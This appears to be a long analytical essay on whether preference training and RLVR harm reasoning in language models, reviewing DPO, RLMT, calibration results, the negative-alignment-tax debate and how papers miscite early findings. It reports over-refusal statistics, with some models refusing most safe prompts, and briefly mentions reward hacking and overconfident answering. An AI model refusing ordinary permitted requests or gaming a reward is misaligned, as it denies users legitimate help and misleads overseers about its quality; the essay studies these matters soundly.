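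Extra training alone is unlikely to explain why the DPO version did better. In their other experiment, the team trained the SFT model to imitate the answers that DPO treats as better, without showing it the worse ones. This lowered its scores on every test in the comparison, whereas DPO with the same answers raised them. Earlier experiments with DPO on maths had lacked this control.

A model can improve by learning to prefer answers weaker than its own over even weaker ones, although imitating those same answers would make it worse. Suppose a model writes answers that score 7 out of 10, and it trains on pairs in which the chosen answer scores 6 and the rejected one 3. Imitating the chosen answers pulls the model down toward 6. Comparing the two teaches it what makes a 6 better than a 3, and going further in the same direction may take it above 7. Ai2 calls this approach delta learning and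 stresses that the difference between the two answers matters most.

DPO can cause likelihood displacement, but any displacement in the Olmo experiments was evidently not bad enough to spoil the later training. Karouzos and colleagues also found that DPO removed little of the reasoning version's remaining variety. RLVR would therefore still have started with nearly as wide a range of solutions as without DPO.

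### Rewarding a chain of thought for a good chat reply

In these pipelines, the long chains of thought came from training on problems with checkable answers. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) instead trains a model to think at length before ordinary chat replies, with a preference reward model scoring the results. Its method, RLMT, also uses GRPO. The control models received ordinary RLHF and replied without thinking first.

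The thinking models scored 1.5 to 4 points higher on average across all the benchmarks, with the largest advantage in chat and creative writing. They were usually better at recalling facts, too. The best of them, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, beat two open models ten times its size by 9 to 22 points and outscored GPT-4o on chat and creative writing.

Preference rewards can therefore teach a model to use a chain of thought well, which weakens the idea that they inevitably push models to skip steps. Rewarding good replies reinforces whatever the model wrote before them, which in this case was useful thinking.

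The experiment doesn't show whether preference training helped or harmed mathematics, because both groups had it and the difference between them was the thinking. Chat benchmarks don't guard against reward hacking either, since their judges may share the reward model's preferences. A better test would be to take a model that had already been through RLVR, train its chains of thought on a preference reward for several thousand steps, and test it on AIME problems during that training.

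### A tax on RLVR

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident, worse at following instructions in long replies, and easier to attack. They call these effects an "RLVR tax". This reverses the old complaint that preference training harms reasoning, and the Qwen3 scores fit it to some extent. After reasoning RL, the model scored only 73.0 on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, and the general-purpose stages raised that to 85.0.

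Tu and colleagues tested one part of the claim on factual questions. They counted how often each model gave no answer, then measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on the questions that all models of the same size had attempted.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B model distilled from R1 (SFT) | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
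| 32B reasoning model trained with RL | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning models almost never declined to answer, although they were no more accurate than the ordinary assistant. That would be worse for a user who wants the model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know. The model trained on R1's solutions by SFT changed just as much as the one trained with reinforcement learning, so the name "RLVR tax" is too narrow.

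Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 can't isolate the effect of RLVR, because R1 also went through two rounds of SFT and some preference training. R1 was better calibrated than V3, which is the opposite of the tax's expected effect.

Tu and colleagues also show that scores can easily change when someone else measures them. They retested a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, using the same settings for every model and averaging over 32 attempts per problem. It scored 45.6% on AIME 2024, where its developers had reported 48.1%, and 85.7% on the AMC, another maths competition, where they had reported 79.3%. The 2.5-point gap on AIME is about as large as Qwen3's entire loss on AIME. A two-point change between training stages is therefore worth discussing only if one team measured both scores in the same way.

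### What a base model can already do

Preference training can harm reasoning only if the base model already has some reasoning ability. How much it has is hard to determine, and this is part of what researchers disagree about when they debate reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), argue that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. The base model would also write their RLVR models' solutions if sampled often enough. As training went on, the range of problems that a model could solve at all often shrank. They found that distillation, where a model learns from a stronger one's solutions, could add new ways of reasoning.

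The *Qwen3 Technical Report* contains a small test of the same idea. The team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on larger models' answers (distillation), then trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with further distillation. The table shows how often each model solved an AIME problem in one attempt, and how many of the 30 problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts.

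| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, 64 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 55.0% | 27 of 30 | 42.8% | 25 of 30 |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 27 of 30 | 55.5% | 25 of 30 |
| After more distillation | 74.4% | 28 of 30 | 65.5% | 26 of 30 |

Reinforcement learning raised the one-attempt score by about 13 points on both exams but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve in 64 attempts. This agrees with Yue and colleagues. Yang and colleagues go further and say that distillation expanded the model's reasoning potential, but their evidence is only one extra problem solved in each exam.

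Others think that RLVR can add new abilities if developers do it well. Tu and colleagues, who review both sides, cite ProRL, a method that trains for much longer and periodically resets the reference model. Its developers report that the trained model found solutions the base model never produced, however often they sampled it, and that the gains were largest on tasks where the base model was weakest. Other researchers obtained similar results by giving extra reward for correct solutions to which the model assigned a low probability. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that the question was still in dispute in June 2026.

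Part of the dispute is about what counts as solving a problem. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so a program that guessed at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,000 tries with probability

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

With 64 tries, it would succeed only about 6% of the time. A base model that gets credit for any correct answer in a thousand attempts may therefore look much more capable than it is. Tu and colleagues point to a stricter measure that also requires valid reasoning, and RLVR often shows larger gains on it.

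The choice of measure matters just as much for preference training. If a preference stage narrows the range of a model's solutions, the model's score can rise when it gets one attempt at each problem and fall when it gets many. This counts as an improvement if ability means what the model usually does, but as damage if ability means anything the model could ever produce.

The term "base model" has become less clear since GPT-3. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but they noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have picked up some of its reasoning from assistants that had been through preference training.

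## How papers and commentators cite the early results

Researchers and commentators still cite the InstructGPT paper, the GPT-4 report and Lin and colleagues' study of averaging as evidence of what preference training does to a model. Some claim more than these sources showed, whether they are arguing that the training does harm or that it doesn't. Readers can usually find the specific phrase that goes beyond the source.

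### When post-training becomes RLHF

The mistake about text-davinci-002 persisted after it was corrected. Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), which defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI, appeared about two months after janus reported that OpenAI had trained the model with SFT. One commenter argued that RLHF distorts a model's picture of the world in unpredictable ways, and cited janus's essay as evidence.

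Christiano replied that the loss of variety was real and intentional. He thought the essay's wider conclusions came from cherry-picked or misleading examples or had no data behind them. He also thought almost all the differences the commenter described came from SFT. Someone else pointed out that the essay wasn't about an RLHF model. The commenter accepted that the worry applied to SFT too, but was still more concerned about RLHF because developers would probably scale it up further.

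This slip was easy to make because, as another participant noted in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, some people used "RLHF" only for PPO against a reward model, while others used it for any training on human ratings. The broader sense includes FeedME, the method behind text-davinci-002, so two people could agree on what OpenAI did and still disagree about whether RLHF had caused the collapse.

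A negative test didn't end the belief either. In the March 2023 post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, Conjecture's researchers compared the SFT and RLHF models. One commenter replied that the phenomenon was obvious to anyone who used the models, and that janus might be "right for the wrong reasons". By then the belief no longer depended on the example that had spread it. The commenter's guess was reasonable, and Kirk and colleagues later found some support for it in summaries.

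*Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, gives two versions of what causes the loss of diversity. The summary at the top calls the loss a side effect of "preference-learning approaches like RLHF", while the first sentence of the text describes it as following post-training "like RLHF or instruction-tuning". The second version is safer because SFT removed most of the variety in the Olmo models, but a reader who quotes only the summary will repeat the attribution to preference learning.

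Calibration results have been cited in a similar way. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) cite the GPT-4 report twice and name a different cause each time. In the introduction, they cite it for documenting how RLHF affects calibration. Later they write that "instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration, even when accuracy improves".

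OpenAI's plots can't support either version because they don't separate the stages of post-training. The remark about accuracy also slightly overstates the change, since GPT-4's exam average hardly changed.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish poor calibration from poor reasoning. They give the example of two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one model's confidence is accurate, its user gets a warning about the other 10%. They don't mention that adjusting the temperature can remove much of the calibration error, so their readers don't learn how easily a developer can reduce it.

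Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also looked through the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The lack of results may help explain why people still rely on the plot in GPT-4's March 2023 report, since few other reports from leading developers include a before-and-after calibration result.

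### When one small model becomes every model

*The Alignment Tax*, an April 2026 commentary for software developers, changes its evidence in several ways. (A different paper, about growing sameness in models' responses, has the same title.) Its main figures come from OpenLLaMA-3B, the model that Lin and colleagues trained. It reports that as the reward rose from 0.16 to 0.35, the model lost 16 points on SQuAD, 17 on DROP and 5.7 on translation. It then calls this loss "a fundamental property of how RLHF works".

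The biggest step is from one model with 3 billion parameters to RLHF in general. Bai and colleagues had warned against exactly this kind of extrapolation, and their own large models improved. But the details change as well:

- The commentary describes performance as falling "in lockstep" with rising reward. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy on common sense and general knowledge rose at first.
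- It blames the training for interfering with abilities the base model already had. Lin and colleagues measured their losses from the SFT model.
- It presents the DROP score as numerical reasoning. DROP does require some, but the scorer also takes points off a correct answer for extra words.
- It concludes that the model trades ability for safety, although by its own account the reward model encoded preferences about helpfulness too.

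The commentary recommends the repair, Lin and colleagues' averaging method, only much later, after long passages on needless refusals and how to measure them. It also recommends projecting safety updates away from other abilities, which according to the commentary guarantees no first-order interference with benchmark performance. Even this limited guarantee would be surprising if RLHF inherently reduced ability.

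The commentary tries to reconcile the two by arguing that safety training is a constraint and that constraints always reduce performance. This would be right for a model that already had its best possible maths score, because a constraint can't raise that maximum. But real models score well below it, so training them for another purpose can still raise their scores. For example, DPO slightly raised the GSM8K score of the largest Tülu 3 model.

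The same commentary cites refusal rates from a benchmark called OR-Bench, which don't measure reasoning. On the benchmark's hard setting, Claude 3 Opus rejected 91% of safe prompts, Llama-3-70B 37.7% and GPT-4o 6.7%. Developers had given all three models some preference training, so the wide spread suggests that how often a model refuses depends heavily on how that training was done.

Surveys of the research literature can also overstate the early results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, from September 2025, uses the word "inevitably" to describe the loss in reasoning, although that loss varied greatly with the training examples.

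A second survey from the same month is more favorable to preference training. In its introduction, Liu and colleagues credit Ouyang and colleagues with making RLHF a cornerstone of alignment and present reinforcement learning for reasoning as building on that success. They don't mention there that the InstructGPT models lost points on reading and translation. They support their account with a table of gains from reinforcement learning, but no row compares a model before and after preference training alone.

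The table doesn't always start from the right model, either. It lists DeepSeek-V3, the finished assistant, as the baseline for R1-Zero, which gives a gain of 31.8 points on AIME. DeepSeek had actually trained R1-Zero from the base model, which scored only 15.6%, so the true gain was much larger. (One row does isolate reinforcement learning. Magistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, rose from 32.2% to 65.8% on AIME from the same starting checkpoint.)

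*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* also blurs the distinction between the base model and the assistant when it describes current reasoning models as built on well-trained chat models, with DeepSeek-V3 as an example. R1-Zero's success would show that strong reasoning can follow ordinary preference training only if R1-Zero had started from the assistant, but it started from the base model.

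### A claim that keeps its conditions

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* avoids these steps. It states only that safety alignment "can change reasoning or utility metrics under particular training and evaluation protocols". It also recommends judging RLHF, DPO and training on AI feedback separately, since they differ in objective and data.

This caution comes partly from how the survey handled its 373 studies. Its rule was to record a benchmark result with the test version and conditions, and a safety method's result with any reported loss of usefulness. If a study left those details out, the survey kept only a narrower claim. Papers following such a rule would have cited the OpenLLaMA figures with the model's size, the name of each test and the average result.

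I think the resulting sentence is correct but nearly useless to a developer, because it doesn't give the direction or size of the effect, so almost any result would be consistent with it. A careful writer can still say something definite, such as that DPO lowered the largest Tülu 3 model's MATH score and RLVR then raised it above its pre-DPO level.

*EvalSafetyGap* is also less neutral in one of its tables, which lists the alignment tax as a possible symptom of optimizing an imperfect measure. That explanation covers a flawed reward but not forgetting, which can happen even when the reward is perfect.

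### The argument for a negative tax

In 2024 some people working on alignment argued that the alignment tax could be negative, meaning that the properties that make a model aligned also make it more capable. Their main existing example was RLHF, which made models less toxic and which developers adopted widely because it also improved performance on tasks and in conversation. They argued that GPT-4 was both better aligned and more useful than its base model, whereas an alignment tax would have made it less useful. They also cited Bai and colleagues' paper.

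They called RLHF an imperfect safety method and doubted that it would scale to much more powerful systems. They also noted that it seemed to work better on larger models, without claiming to know how far that trend would continue, so their citation preserved this part of Bai and colleagues' finding.

But the argument is about usefulness rather than ability. A base model that continues a question with four more questions is useless to most people, whatever it knows. The gains in OpenAI's exam comparison and in Bai and colleagues' benchmarks were small or absent once the prompt contained worked examples, so they give little reason to think that preference training made the models better at reasoning.

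One critic replied with nearly the same point, that usefulness and alignment overlap because a model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned. In the critic's description of a real tax, the base model is reluctant to work but occasionally shows great competence, given the right prompt and some luck, while the RLHF version reliably writes code like a novice.

That is a good test, and Bai and colleagues' pass@k results for code come close to providing it. If the model without RLHF had been more skilled but less reliable, it should have overtaken the RLHF model as the number of attempts grew, but it never did.

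Another reply was that raters in RLHF usually reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the gain in usefulness could come entirely from rewarding helpfulness. If developers told raters to ignore harmlessness, the model might become even more useful. On this view, RLHF as a whole can look beneficial even though its safety part makes the model less useful. The proponents accepted that calling a whole technique negative may be too simple.

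Others objected to using the model's score before preference training as the baseline, because the developer could have spent the same money on something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million dollars would raise a test score by 4 points if spent on preference training and by 10 if spent elsewhere. A developer that chooses preference training has a negative tax by the before-and-after comparison, since the score rose, but has given up 6 points. That comparison tests whether preference training damages a model, but a company deciding how to spend its money also needs to compare the alternatives.

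The proponents' other example was OpenAI's o1, whose results they took as strong evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both ability and safety. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that it trained o1 this way. As with text-davinci-002, people had attributed a model's behavior to a particular training method without knowing how the model was trained.

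The proponents had also surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers with grant funding, and reported that a significant majority didn't see alignment and capabilities as mutually exclusive. That result doesn't show how many researchers believe preference training harms reasoning, because someone could expect the training to lower mathematics scores by a few points and still consider the two goals compatible.

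### What the claims imply for developers

Leike and Ouyang et al. had argued that a high alignment tax would discourage developers from aligning their models. Proponents of a negative tax used the same reasoning to argue that even a company with no interest in safety will adopt an alignment technique if it makes its models more competitive. They thought the leading labs had adopted RLHF mostly for this reason.

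In the 2023 debate, critics of RLHF research accepted that RLHF made better products but considered it dangerous for that reason, while other people feared that its drawbacks would make it impractical. One critic argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT's success had sped up AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have.

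Christiano disputed the comparison, replying that the underlying model had improved a great deal between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for conversation and made it easy for the public to try. He thought the difference between text-davinci-002, trained with SFT, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, was real but modest, and that SFT on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. In a later note he added that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a system's behavior compared with the training that developers would otherwise have used.

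The critic's best counterexample was Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, its failures would suggest that SFT wasn't an adequate substitute. But the critic was relying on another writer's guess about the training, and a third participant blamed poor data, because Sydney repeated itself in a way that other models trained without RLHF did not.

Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate what AI systems can do, so progress would seem slower for a while and then more abrupt. This assumes that models already have much of their ability before preference training. If so, preference training could make them much more useful without changing their reasoning.

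All these arguments about incentives depend on what customers will pay for, and reasoning scores are only part of that. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers even though the model had lost points on DROP. A model could also keep all its mathematical ability and still lose customers because it refuses ordinary requests. *The Alignment Tax* describes companies in which one team tries to make the model refuse harmful requests more often, another tries to satisfy users, and neither is responsible for balancing the two goals.

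The commentary proposes a shared measure for both teams. They would take requests that contain sensitive words, such as clinical terms for self-harm, replace those words with neutral synonyms and compare the quality of the answers. The commentary calls the gap "your alignment tax". This is a sensible way to find needless caution, but it compares a model only with itself. If preference training had damaged the model's arithmetic, both sets of answers would contain the same mistakes and the measured gap would be zero.
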